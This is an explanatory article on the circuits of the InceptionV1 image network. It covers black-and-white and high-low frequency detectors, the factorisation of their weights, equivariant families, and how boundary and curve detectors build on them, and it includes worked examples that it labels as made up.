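The Circuits group proposed that black-and-white detectors could help the network recognise greyscale images, which may be correlated with some ImageNet categories, and gave the example of a unit that detects black-and-white portraits. ImageNet, the set of labelled photographs InceptionV1 was trained on, contains some greyscale images. In *Colorful Image Colorization*, Zhang, Isola and Efros filtered these out of 48,000 validation images and kept 47,023, so about 2% were greyscale. Their threshold for greyscale was deliberately strict, so a faintly tinted old photograph could still count as colour.

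If the training set has the same share, it contains roughly 26,000 greyscale images, which is plenty to learn from. The proposal also needs some categories to have a larger share than others, but Zhang and colleagues did not break the figure down by category. The group's suggestion is reasonable but remains a guess.

Other researchers have tested networks on greyscale images. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* reports that converting images to greyscale raised the VGG-M network's error rate from 27.5% to 51.1%. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) describes a similar test on InceptionV1. Accuracy fell by 84% for lifeboats, 58% for tennis balls and 42% for lipsticks, but hardly changed for seats, electronic equipment and wheeled vehicles.

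Converting the whole image to greyscale should make black-and-white detectors active all over it, which could count against "lifeboat". The orange detectors would also stop firing, and that alone could be enough to explain the drop. These results therefore cannot show whether the black-and-white detectors contribute.

A mixed3a unit also covers only about a quarter of the image's width, so a white wall in a colour photograph should activate the detector just as a greyscale portrait does. To classify a whole photograph as greyscale, some later unit would have to check that the detector is active almost everywhere. The weights of mixed3b unit 208, the centre-surround unit built from contrasts between colour and black-and-white, suggest that the network uses the absence of colour to compare neighbouring parts of an image. For now, there is better evidence for this use than for classifying whole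 photographs as greyscale.

### Tests of the NOT-OR account

The most direct test would be to take colour photographs, fade them gradually to grey without changing their brightness, and record the unit's value before the ReLU. The value should rise steadily as the colour fades, whatever the original hue. Blank grey images would show whether the bias is enough to activate the unit.

Images of one uniform colour would be a harder test. Many colour features in conv2d2 respond to contrasts, and a perfectly balanced contrast unit is inactive on a plain red patch. If all the mixed3a unit's inputs were balanced in this way, it would respond to plain red as it does to grey, and "absence of colour contrast" would be a better description of what it detects.

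Removing one colour input at a time would test the wiring. With the red input set to zero, the unit should respond more to red images and exactly as before to images that never activated that input. If several inputs cover overlapping hues, removing one might have little effect, so the test would have to remove them in groups.

Nobody appears to have published any of these tests for the mixed3a unit. In the closest work, Engilberge and colleagues compared how units in VGG-19 respond to colour images and to greyscale versions of them. They subtracted each unit's average activation on the greyscale images from its average on the originals, so a negative score means that the unit is more active without colour. The late layer that they plotted has both positive and negative scores. About 7% of the units in each layer passed their threshold for colour sensitivity, but they used the absolute value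 of the score, so this figure includes both units that colour excites and units that it inhibits. They also found a unit that responded to almost every hue except one, which looks like a narrower version of detecting the absence of colour.

### Colour and black-and-white in separate branches

The clustering of black-and-white detectors in mixed3a's 5×5 branch is very unlikely to be an accident. *Branch Specialization* gives only an upper bound on the probability. For nine units placed at random among the layer's 256, the chance that all of them land in the branch's 32 places is

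$$\binom{32}{9}\Big/\binom{256}{9}\approx 2.5\times10^{-9}$$

The calculation rules out random placement, even if the researchers noticed the pattern before calculating its probability. If they had looked at 20 families and four branches, multiplying the probability by 80 would still give only about two in ten million. Only a serious bias in how they sorted the units would undermine the result. The calculation doesn't show what caused the pattern.

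Voss and colleagues suggest a feedback loop during training, in which the first half of a branch learns features that are useful to the second half, and the second half increasingly learns features it can build from them. The bottleneck makes this plausible in mixed3a. The 32 units receive input from conv2d2 only through 16 channels, so once those channels carry mostly colour, the branch is well suited only to colour detectors.

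Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, analysed a simpler arrangement in which identical branches run side by side and the network adds up their outputs. For branch $k$ with weights $\theta_k$ and output $v_k$, the gradient that drives learning is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_k}=\Big(\frac{\partial v_k}{\partial\theta_k}\Big)^{\!T}\frac{dL}{df}$$

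where $f$ is the summed output and $L$ measures its error. All branches share the second factor, which shrinks to zero once the network as a whole gets an example right. The first factor belongs to one branch and tends to be small if that branch is inactive. A branch that already responds to some kind of image therefore does most of the learning about it, and the others have little reason to catch up. When Brokman and Gilboa trained 16 such branches on CIFAR-10, some specialised in particular classes and others contributed almost nothing. InceptionV1 keeps its branches' outputs separate and gives them different windows, so the analysis supports the general idea of feedback without explaining why colour should be the dividing line.

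Bozoukov found that colour features in a later layer, mixed4d, draw largely on a 1×1 branch, which makes it less likely that colour detection needs a large window. This finding also fits poorly with Bozoukov's conclusion that similar features end up in branches of the same window size throughout the network. The separation between branches is usually incomplete, since many features are spread across them, as Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports for mixed3b.

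AlexNet is a cleaner case because its two halves had the same window size. Krizhevsky and colleagues divided the network because it was too big for the three gigabytes of memory on one graphics processor. Each processor held 48 of the 96 first-layer filters, and second-layer units received input only from filters on their own processor. Colour and black-and-white filters formed on separate processors in every training run, though which processor got the colour filters varied.

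Voss and colleagues think that branches bring out a division between filters that already exists in ordinary networks. In the connections between InceptionV1's first two layers, which have no branches, the strongest factor after colour seemed to be frequency, or how fine or coarse a pattern is. This suggested that a network with more branches would divide its filters by frequency as well as colour. When they built a small network with four branches in its first layer, one branch specialised in fine black-and-white patterns, one in medium and mostly black-and-white patterns, one in medium colour patterns and one in coarse colour patterns.

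## High-low frequency detectors and their wiring

The small four-branch network that Voss and colleagues built sorted its filters by fineness as well as by colour. In InceptionV1, 15 of the 256 units in mixed3a compare fine and coarse patterns directly, responding when one side of their field contains fine detail and the other something smooth or coarse. Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, studied what activates these units and traced the response back through the weights. Their account is much fuller than any published for the colour units.

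The name refers to spatial frequency, which is how often a pattern repeats per unit of distance. Stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have a frequency of 0.25 cycles per pixel, and stripes that repeat every 40 pixels have one of 0.025. Feathers, gravel and small print contain a lot of high frequencies, while soft shading contains mostly low ones. AZoLifeSciences' *Newly Discovered Neurons Respond to Complex Spatial Frequencies* (2026) uses the same definition in a report on mouse neurons with a similar two-part preference.

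Blur removes high frequencies first. Blurring an image with a Gaussian of width $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of a wave of frequency $f$ by

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

With $\sigma=2$ pixels, the 4-pixel stripes keep less than 1% of their contrast and the 40-pixel stripes keep about 95%. An out-of-focus background therefore loses its fine detail but keeps its broad light and dark areas. A sharp object in front of it creates the kind of transition these units respond to.

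Olah and colleagues had not expected to find high-low frequency detectors and were confused by them at first. This made the detectors a useful test case, since one worry about studying circuits was that it might only work for features people would have guessed in advance, such as edges and curves.

### What makes the units respond

Feature visualisation of every unit in the family shows a busy texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, with only the direction differing between units. To look for other patterns that might excite unit 136, Schubert and colleagues optimised a batch of pictures with a diversity term, which rewards differences between them. All the pictures contained the contrast in frequency. Some other patterns formed along the boundary, but the team thought these probably lay outside the unit's effective receptive field, the part of the image that meaningfully affects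 it.

The batch gives little evidence about moderate responses, because every picture in it still has to activate the unit strongly.

The ImageNet photographs that activate the units most strongly often show a textured object in sharp focus against a blurred background, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head or the latticework of a microphone. Others show two parts of the same object, such as the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark, which isn't the edge of any object in the scene. The units respond to a change in frequency whether or not an object ends there, although later units use their output as one sign of a boundary.

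For a more controlled test, the team drew artificial images whose two halves differed in frequency. They rotated these images and also varied the ratio between the two frequencies, partly to check that the results for angle did not depend on one pattern. Each unit responded to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen units covered all 360 degrees. Line detectors only have to cover 180 degrees, because a line looks the same after half a turn. Rotating a high-low image by half a turn swaps its fine and coarse sides, so a different unit responds.

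These tests show more about what excites the units than about what inhibits them. The nearest evidence on inhibition comes from AlexNet, where Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, had already described similar units, which they called blur-contrast boundary units. They searched about 36 million image patches for the ten that raised each second-layer unit's value most and the ten that lowered it most. One unit's most exciting patches had a blurry or blank area at the lower left and fine texture at the upper right, and its most inhibiting patches had the opposite arrangement. The exciting patches also tended to run from light to dark in the same direction, so brightness may explain part of that unit's response.

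Entezari and Bair's study also shows that a simpler test can easily miss such units. They first showed the network 362 plain shapes at seven levels of blur and picked out units that responded best to moderate blur. Blurring a whole shape can raise the response from one side of a blur-contrast unit while lowering it from the other. Only one such unit in the second layer passed their strict test, although when they inspected all 256 units in that layer individually, they judged 36 to be mainly of this type. In the third layer, a substantial share of the units that passed were blur-contrast units. Schubert and colleagues' two-sided images avoid the problem because each side has its own frequency.

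Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors and said all seven could be adapted to high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports most of them. The main one it omits is the last, setting the weights by hand according to the explanation and checking that the resulting unit behaves like the original.

### Two explanations for the direction

Each high-low frequency detector responds to transitions in a particular direction. Schubert and colleagues considered two explanations for how the direction arises.

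Under what the team called the invariant→equivariant hypothesis, the inputs from conv2d2, the layer before, have no relevant direction. Some respond to fine texture and others to coarse pattern, however the image is rotated. The detector's direction would come entirely from the positions where it gives each kind of input a positive or negative weight. Invariant units respond the same way when the image rotates, while equivariant units come in rotated versions, with a different version responding as the image turns.

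The other explanation, the equivariant→equivariant hypothesis, is that conv2d2 already has units that respond to a transition from fine to coarse in a particular direction, and the mixed3a units get their direction from those units. In the extreme case, a mixed3a unit would copy an earlier one. In a milder case, it would combine several rough versions into a better one, as the curve detectors in mixed3b build on the smaller ones in mixed3a. This was a reasonable guess, because the network's edge and curve detectors get their directions this way, and a handful of conv2d2 units respond to different textures on different sides.

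A detector could give the same responses whether it inherited its direction from its inputs or got it from their arrangement, but its weights would look different. If detectors inherited their directions, those facing different ways would rely on different conv2d2 units. An input that already detected a vertical transition would have positive weights in a stripe down the middle of the window, where the two textures meet. If the direction came from the arrangement, all the detectors would share the same inputs. Each input would have positive weights on one side of the window and negative weights on the other, with this layout rotated from one detector to the next.

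The published weights fit the second pattern. Most of the strong inputs to unit 110 either excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, or do the reverse. One of these groups responds to generally fine textures and the other to generally coarse ones. Units 136 and 112 have the same two groups of inputs, with the weights arranged at other angles, and the team reported that this holds across the family. The shared inputs include conv2d2 units 89, 90, 98, 102, 119, 123, 163 and 188.

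Schubert and colleagues also noticed that the weights down each column roughly follow the pattern 1, 2, 1. The Sobel filter, which engineers designed by hand to find edges in brightness, has the same pattern. The resemblance makes sense if the detectors do something similar for fineness instead of brightness.

### Factorising the weights

Sorting weights into groups by eye risks finding groups that are not there. The team therefore checked the result with one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of weights as combinations of a few patterns.

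The starting point is the set of expanded weights from conv2d2 to several high-low frequency detectors. The published example uses six. Leaving aside the max-pooling between the layers, each detector has a 3×3 window over 192 input units, which makes 10,368 weights in total. These can be written as a matrix $V$ with one column for each conv2d2 unit and one row for each combination of a detector and a position in its window, giving 54 rows and 192 columns. The factorisation looks for two smaller matrices whose product is as close to $V$ as possible:

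$$V_{(d,p),\,i}\approx\sum_{k=1}^{2}S_{(d,p),\,k}\,C_{k,\,i},\qquad C_{k,i}\ge 0$$

Here $d$ is the detector, $p$ the position and $i$ the conv2d2 unit. Each row of $C$ is a channel factor, which measures how much each conv2d2 unit belongs to group $k$. The spatial factor $S$ measures how strongly detector $d$ weights group $k$ at position $p$. It can have either sign, because a group can excite a detector in one place and inhibit it in another. The method is called one-sided because only $C$ must be non-negative. With two groups, 492 numbers replace the original 10,368.

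A made-up case with two detectors, two positions and four inputs shows how this works. The first two inputs respond to fine texture and the last two to coarse pattern. One detector responds to fine texture on the left and the other to fine texture on the right. The rows of $V$ give the weights of the first detector on the left and right, then those of the second:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1&-1&-1\\-2&-1&1&1\\-2&-1&1&1\\2&1&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\\-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

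The last matrix separates the fine inputs from the coarse ones. The middle matrix shows that the two detectors use the same groups in opposite layouts.

Without the restriction on signs, a single factor would be enough, because every row of $V$ in this example is either $(2,1,-1,-1)$ or its negative. That factor would combine the fine and coarse inputs, giving the fine ones positive signs and the coarse ones negative signs. Requiring non-negative amounts forces the method to put them in separate groups, which are easier to interpret and visualise.

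The restriction does not fully determine the groups, however. Replacing the two rows of the last matrix with $(3,1,0,0)$ and $(1,0,1,1)$ gives the same product, because the extra 1 on the first input cancels. The real spatial factors are close to mirror images of each other, so the same ambiguity nearly applies to them. Even a clean factorisation therefore does not show that one group represents "fine" and the other "coarse", and it helps to test the groups on images directly.

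### The HF-factor and the LF-factor

Schubert and colleagues named the two groups the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. They applied feature visualisation to each factor as a weighted combination of units, which produced a generic fine texture for the HF-factor and a generic coarse pattern for the LF-factor. They also factorised the expanded weights from conv2d1, one layer closer to the pixels, and found the same division. The table gives the five largest coefficients in each factor.

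| Layer | Factor | Five largest coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| conv2d2 | HF | 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.55 |
| conv2d2 | LF | 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36, 0.34 |
| conv2d1 | HF | 0.86, 0.81, 0.64, 0.53, 0.52 |
| conv2d1 | LF | 0.49, 0.48, 0.45, 0.43, 0.42 |

The coefficients are only comparable within a factor. Doubling every coefficient in a channel factor and halving the matching spatial weights leaves the product unchanged, so the larger HF coefficients are not evidence that high frequencies matter more. Within each factor, the coefficients fall slowly. The fifth unit in the conv2d2 HF-factor has 59% of the weight of the first, and the fifth in the LF-factor has 77%. The detectors pool many units with different textures, so no single unit supplies "fineness" or "coarseness".

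To test whether the factors respond to frequency in general, the team measured each factor's response to images with a single region of one frequency, varying the frequency and rotating the region. Rotation had little effect on either factor's response. On average across angles, the HF-factor from conv2d2 responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, over wavelengths from the full width of the image to a tenth of it. The slight dependence on angle may come partly from the images, because a texture made of two perpendicular waves does not look exactly the same from every angle.

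These curves are the best support for the first hypothesis. They show that the ingredients are roughly invariant to rotation before the detectors combine them, which the layout of the weights only suggested. They also make the ambiguous groups less of a concern, because a factor with a large share of the wrong inputs should have responded to both ends of the range.

### Why a uniform texture gives no response

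The following numbers are made up, but the layout is the one that the team described. Let $h_p$ and $l_p$ be the responses of the HF-factor and the LF-factor at position $p$ of a 3×3 window. A detector for fine texture on the left and coarse pattern on the right has the grids

$$S_{HF}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&-1\\2&0&-2\\1&0&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad S_{LF}=-S_{HF}$$

Its activation, with a bias of −2, is

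$$a=\max\Big(0,\;-2+\sum_p S_{HF,p}\,(h_p-l_p)\Big)$$

Suppose fine texture gives $h=1$ and $l=0$, coarse pattern gives $h=0$ and $l=1$, and a blank area gives $h=l=0$. In the last row of the table, the three positions that the diagonal boundary crosses have $h=l=0.5$.

| Image patch | From HF | From LF | Total before bias | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
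| Fine left, coarse right | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Coarse left, fine right | −4 | −4 | −8 | 0 |
| Fine left, blank right | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Fine above, coarse below | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine upper left, coarse lower right | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |

A uniform texture excites the detector on one side and inhibits it equally on the other, so the total is zero however strong the texture is. At a transition from fine texture on the left to coarse texture on the right, both textures excite the detector and neither inhibits it. Rotating the transition by 45 degrees weakens the response and rotating it by 90 degrees removes it, which is why the tuning curves show a response over only a limited range of angles.

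The cancellation depends on the weights in each grid adding up to zero. If the positive weights were slightly larger, a strong uniform texture would leave a small positive total, and the bias would have to be negative enough to suppress it.

The LF-factor makes the response more specific. With the HF-factor alone, the detector would respond equally to a coarse pattern on the right and a blank area there, with a total of 4 for each. With both factors, its response to the coarse pattern is twice its response to the blank area. This example uses made-up values in which the LF units do not respond to a blank area, and a real detector's response depends on whether they do. The shiny screen beside the brushed metal suggests that a nearly featureless surface can be enough for the low-frequency side.

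The calculation also depends on the ReLUs in the earlier layers. Fine and coarse stripes can have the same average brightness, so a filter that compares the average brightness of the two sides would find no difference. Entezari and Bair relate their blur-contrast units to research on second-order boundaries, which separate areas that differ in texture rather than brightness. To detect such a boundary, a network first has to represent the presence of fine stripes as a number that stays positive as the stripes shift. The complex Gabors of conv2d1 do something like this by pooling opposite-sign filters. Once the network has such a number at every position, a weighted sum can compare the two sides.

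### Where the two-factor account is incomplete

Schubert and colleagues pointed out that the network's architecture may make the factors look cleaner than they otherwise would. The 1×1 bottleneck between conv2d2 and these detectors mixes the channels, and the 3×3 convolution after it arranges the result in space, which is very similar to the structure that the factorisation imposes. However, the 1×1 step has 96 channels in this branch, so the weights could have encoded far more than two patterns. The bottleneck may have sharpened the division into fine and coarse, but it could not have forced it. The team also found similar factors in other networks without the bottleneck.

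"High frequency" is a good description of the HF-factor but not an exact one, because bright greens and magentas also activate it slightly. They do the same to some of its components, including conv2d2 unit 123. The team thought this might be why the fine side of the detectors' feature visualisations contains only greens and magentas. The colour response also suggests that a vivid green area beside a grey one could add a little to a detector's total input even if neither had any texture.

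Conv2d2 unit 181 responds to a contrast between textures, so it already has a spatial layout, and it has strong weights to mixed3a unit 70, which could therefore inherit its direction from it. If it did, the weights should form a solid positive stripe down the middle, but they are arranged like those of the other HF inputs, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. The team suggested that unit 181 may respond more strongly to fine patterns despite its layout, and that this preference is what it contributes to unit 70. They did not test this separately, and a small inherited contribution might also produce a slight positive bias.

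The factorisation also relies on expanded weights, which leave out the nonlinear steps between layers. Schubert and colleagues said this was not a great approximation of the network's behaviour but gave a reasonable idea of how an earlier unit would affect a later one if the units in between were active. Only a normalisation of the activations, a max-pooling step and one ReLU separate conv2d2 from the detectors. The conv2d1 result leaves out another ReLU, so it deserves less confidence.

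The factors are also not units of the network. *Visualizing Weights* notes that they no longer line up with the activation functions, which makes the analysis messier. Each conv2d2 unit goes through its own ReLU before the detectors combine it with the others, so $h$ and $l$ in the worked example are summaries that the network never computes directly. *Visualizing Weights* says that a small number of factors can sometimes explain the weights of a whole set of units, and it gives these detectors as a prominent example. Neither that paper nor *High-Low Frequency Detectors* puts a percentage on the claim. It is well established that the two factors capture the main arrangement, but no one has measured how much of the detectors' behaviour would survive with only those factors in place.

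### Equivariant families

The fifteen detectors are an example of an equivariant family, a set of units that detect the same pattern in different orientations. In mathematics, a function $f$ is equivariant if transforming its input has the same effect as transforming its output:

$$f(g\cdot x)=g\cdot f(x)$$

For a family of units, $x$ is an image, $g$ is a rotation and $f(x)$ is the list of the units' activations. Rotating the image moves each activation along the list to the unit for the new angle. Olah and colleagues use curve detectors as their example, with ten rotated copies, one for each of ten rotations. The equation holds only approximately in real networks. Some families are missing rotated copies, and some members have slightly different wiring or respond to something extra.

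The made-up detector illustrates this. A detector for fine texture at the upper left can use the average of the left–right grid and the matching top–bottom grid, multiplied by $\sqrt2$ to keep its strength comparable. With the same bias, its activation is about 3.7 for the vertical transition and 6.5 for the diagonal one, while the original detector's activation falls from 6 to 4. As the image turns, the stronger response shifts from the original detector to the new one. The two peaks, 6 and 6.5, differ because a square grid of weights cannot rotate exactly by 45 degrees.

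Olah and colleagues describe the high-low circuit as an example of the simplest kind of equivariant circuit, in which features without a direction are combined into features with one. They found the same pattern in the units that compare black-and-white with colour. A general colour factor and a black-and-white factor excite these units on opposite sides, and the layout rotates from unit to unit. Centre-surround units such as mixed3b's unit 208 reverse the pattern, combining features with a direction into features without one.

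Recognising such a family saves a lot of work, because explaining one member also explains the others, apart from their angles. If the families reflect something the task requires, a network forced to have rotated copies should learn similar families. Olah and colleagues trained an ImageNet network in which half the units had 16 rotated copies and the other half were invariant to rotation. Its accuracy was very poor because they had not tuned it, but its mixed3b layer contained counterparts of InceptionV1's curve, boundary and fur detectors, among others. This supports the idea that, at least for those types, the families are more than a convenient way of sorting units.

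The Circuits group found its families by looking through units one at a time. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, automated the search for mixed3b. The method is a variant of a sparse autoencoder. It receives the layer's activations at one point of an image and learns to predict the activations at the matching point in 32 versions of that image, made from 16 rotations with and without a reflection. Each learned feature therefore has 32 blocks of output weights, one for each version, and rotating the feature amounts to shifting the blocks. Gorton measured how alike two features are by trying every transformation and keeping the best match:

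$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\big(\mathbf f_i,\;g(\mathbf f_j)\big)$$

Here $\mathbf f_i$ is the list of output weights for feature $i$, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Features that are rotated or reflected copies of each other get a score near 1. Grouping features by this score produced clusters that largely matched the families sorted by hand. These clusters were more distinct than those from an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Comparing the blocks within a single feature also reveals its symmetry. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, while a line feature matched itself after half a turn. Gorton cites the high-low frequency detectors as a family found by hand, but the experiment did not cover mixed3a, where they are found.

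Rotated families also occur outside convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that curve detectors in the second layer of a vision transformer together cover the full range of angles.

More recently, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the members of a family are separate features. In *Structuring Sparsity*, they re-examined InceptionV1's curve detectors with a method that can assign a group of directions to one feature, whereas an ordinary sparse autoencoder assigns only one. One group was active for curves at every angle, and the angle determined where in the group's space the activation lay. They conclude that the individual curve detectors all read from one continuous feature, and that counting them separately splits that feature up.

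The same could be true of the high-low frequency detectors, and their wiring makes it plausible. In the idealised version, a detector whose fine side faces the direction $\theta$ has the activation

$$a_\theta=\max\big(0,\;b+G_x\cos\theta+G_y\sin\theta\big)$$

where $G_x$ and $G_y$ measure how much finer the texture is on the left than on the right, and above than below. All fifteen units would then be reading the same two numbers from different angles. The direction of the pair $(G_x,G_y)$ gives the direction of the transition, and its length gives the strength.

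The curve feature was more complicated than this. Fel and colleagues split its variation with angle into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn, and these accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Two numbers would have been enough only if the first wave had accounted for all of it. Some of the extra waves are expected, because any family of units that each respond to a narrow range of angles will produce them, so their presence does not by itself show that the network uses them for different purposes.

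If the high-low frequency detectors do form one continuous feature, that feature would still combine the HF-factor and the LF-factor in the same rotating layout. But the fifteen units would be samples of a single feature, and their number and spacing might have no special meaning.

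## How later layers use these detectors to find boundaries and shapes

The high-low frequency detectors in mixed3a feed into the next layer, mixed3b, where they mainly contribute to units that detect object boundaries. These units respond where an object meets another object or its background. Because shadows and printed stripes also have edges, boundary detectors combine several kinds of earlier unit instead of relying on edge detectors alone.

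### How one unit detects a vertical boundary

Mixed3b unit 345 detects vertical boundaries. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* lists four kinds of unit that excite it: edge, colour-contrast, high-low frequency and end-of-line detectors. End-of-line detectors respond where a line stops, and they are presumably useful here because an object in front of a striped background cuts off the stripes at its outline.

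The high-low frequency detectors that excite unit 345 respond to a change of texture across a vertical line, and their positive weights form a vertical line in the unit's window. If the side of a textured object runs down the middle of the window, these detectors respond at several heights and their contributions add up. A horizontal outline activates different detectors, which don't excite unit 345 in this way.

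Any one of these cues can be missing at a real boundary. The table shows a made-up unit that adds up the responses of edge, colour-contrast and high-low frequency detectors, with a weight of 1 on each and a bias of −3.

| Image | Edge | Colour | High-low | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp black dog, blurred green lawn | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Sharp brown dog, blurred brown carpet | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
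| Smooth red ball on smooth green cloth | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Shadow across a lawn | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Brushed metal beside a shiny screen | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

No single cue is necessary, and two weak cues together can be enough to activate the unit. But one strong cue can also make it respond when it shouldn't. In the last row, it responds as strongly to two parts of the same MP3 player as to the dog on the carpet.

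It is unclear how much the real boundary detectors depend on each cue. The Circuits group suggested that high-low frequency detectors may be the most important, but some of the strongest weights come from edge detectors. Removing one kind of input at a time would help settle this.

### Either side can be the detailed one

Unit 345 responds about equally whether the fine texture is on the left or the right. It pools separate mixed3a units that detect the two versions, which makes it a union over cases. The complex Gabors of conv2d1 do the same for edges, whichever side is bright.

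The made-up high-low detector from the previous section shows why the pooling needs two sets of units. Let $G$ be its total before the bias of −2, so that $G$ is positive when the finer texture is on the left and negative when it is on the right. The detector for each direction, and their sum, are

$$L=\max(0,\,G-2),\qquad R=\max(0,\,-G-2),\qquad L+R=\max(0,\,|G|-2)$$

The sum $L+R$ is 6 for both $G=8$ and $G=-8$, and 0 for a uniform texture. Without the two ReLUs, it would be −4 for every image. A single weighted sum of fineness at different positions can't replace the two detectors. Its weights must add up to zero to give zero for every uniform texture, and the sum then has opposite signs for the two directions.

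Expanded weights leave out those ReLUs, so they hide the connection. *Visualizing Weights* shows this with conv2d2 unit 89, one of the shared inputs to the high-low frequency detectors. Unit 89 strongly affects the detectors that feed unit 345, but its expanded weights to unit 345 itself nearly cancel out. The article suggests instead calculating the gradient for a particular image, or the largest gradient any image can produce. In the example, the gradient of $L+R$ with respect to $G$ is 1 when the left side is much finer, −1 when the right side is much finer, and 0 in between. Factorising the weights doesn't solve the problem, because the basic method puts detectors for both directions into one component.

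Three other object boundary detectors, units 376, 368 and 151, are also largely unaffected by which side of a boundary has the high-frequency pattern. When the researchers grouped the high-low frequency detectors by angle, regardless of which side was high-frequency, the weights within each group were very similar. The Circuits group found that the direction of a colour change also makes little difference to boundary detectors.

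Some sensitivity to direction remains. Unit 376 responds more strongly to fur on one side, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a sparse autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one. This sensitivity may be useful because later layers receive their input through mixed3b. If every mixed3b unit pooled the two directions, later layers could not recover which side had the finer texture.

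### Inhibition where an object should continue

High-low frequency detectors can also inhibit a later unit. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* gives the example of mixed3b unit 314, which it calls a double boundary detector. Some of the unit's weights are strongly positive, at places and angles where a boundary should be, and others are strongly negative, where the object should continue unbroken. As with unit 345, the angle of the transition matters, but which side has the finer texture makes little difference.

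A simplified unit for an object with a left and a right boundary could compute

$$a=\max(0,\;b_{\text{left}}+b_{\text{right}}-2\,b_{\text{middle}}-1)$$

where each $b$ is 1 if there is a vertical boundary at that position and 0 otherwise. An object with both sides in view and nothing dividing it gives 1. A single boundary gives 0. A row of narrow objects with boundaries at all three positions also gives 0, although it would give 1 without the negative weight.

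The unit receives no positive signal that the middle is continuous. An unbroken region does not activate the detectors that inhibit the unit, so this part of the circuit responds the same way to a blank wall and a dog's flank. The excitation has to come from elsewhere, as it does for the black-and-white detectors.

### Other uses of high-low frequency detectors

To see which mixed3b units depend most on the high-low frequency detectors, Schubert's team ranked the units by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of their weights from the whole family. Eight of the top twenty units take part in boundary detection, and object boundary detectors are especially common among them. Even if boundary detectors made up a fifth of the layer, chance would put only about four in the top twenty. The ranking counts inhibition as well as excitation, since squaring removes the signs, and it doesn't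 account for how often each detector is active.

The detectors also contribute to units for bumps, divots, and line-like and curve-like shapes. One of these, unit 365, responds to an hourglass shape. Unit 276 is a centre-surround detector for texture instead of colour. A ring of high-low frequency detectors could produce this response, just as a ring of colour-contrast units produces a colour centre-surround response. But unit 276 also relies heavily on some earlier centre-surround and texture units, so the ring would be only part of its wiring.

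### From small curves to large curves and circles

Curve detectors combine smaller pieces in much the same way as boundary detectors. Those in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The positive weights from a mixed3a curve detector of the same orientation lie along a curve. Olah and colleagues found that when the mixed3a detector has a slightly different orientation, its weights are often stronger towards the end of the curve that it matches better. This is expected, because a curve's direction changes along its length.

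*Curve Detectors* reports that the curve units in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to a curve turned by 180 degrees, an effect it calls an echo. The mixed3b units have no echoes, and the inhibition from curve detectors for the opposite orientation may explain why. Suppose an upward-curve detector in mixed3a has an activation of 1 for an upward curve and 0.2 for a downward one, and a downward-curve detector has the reverse. A later unit that subtracts the second detector's activation from the first's gets 0.8 for an upward curve and −0.8 for a downward one, which the ReLU sets to 0. With excitation from the upward-curve detector alone, the later unit would still have an activation of 0.2 for the downward curve.

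The network next combines curves into circles. A circle detector has positive weights on curve detectors of every orientation, each at the part of the ring where a circle has that orientation. Moving each curve to the opposite side of the ring makes the curves face away from the middle. The Circuits group calls a detector with this arrangement an evolute detector.

Curve detectors combine into shape detectors at several sizes. Olah and colleagues show small curve detectors from conv2d2 forming a small circle detector in mixed3a, medium ones from mixed3a forming an evolute detector in mixed3b, and large ones from mixed3b forming both circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a. Line-like units can form a crude circle detector even before the network has proper curve detectors. It responds to short edges at right angles to the lines running out from its centre. A unit that responds to edges parallel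 to those lines detects lines spreading outwards.

The curve wiring is better supported than most circuits because Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, built a copy by hand that responds much like the original units. Vision transformers, which have a different architecture, show a related pattern. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* found that these models combine lines at different angles into curve detectors.

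### Left-facing and right-facing dog heads

The dog-head circuit, the earlier example of a union over cases, is deeper in the network and spans four layers. Its left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other over three of those layers before later units pool them.

If $l$ and $r$ are the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, the simplest version of this circuit gives

$$\max(0,\,l-r)+\max(0,\,r-l)=|l-r|$$

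The made-up values below compare this with pooling the evidence directly.

| Image | $l$ | $r$ | Pooled without inhibition | Pooled with inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head facing left | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Head facing right | 0.2 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Jumble of eyes, fur and snout | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0 |

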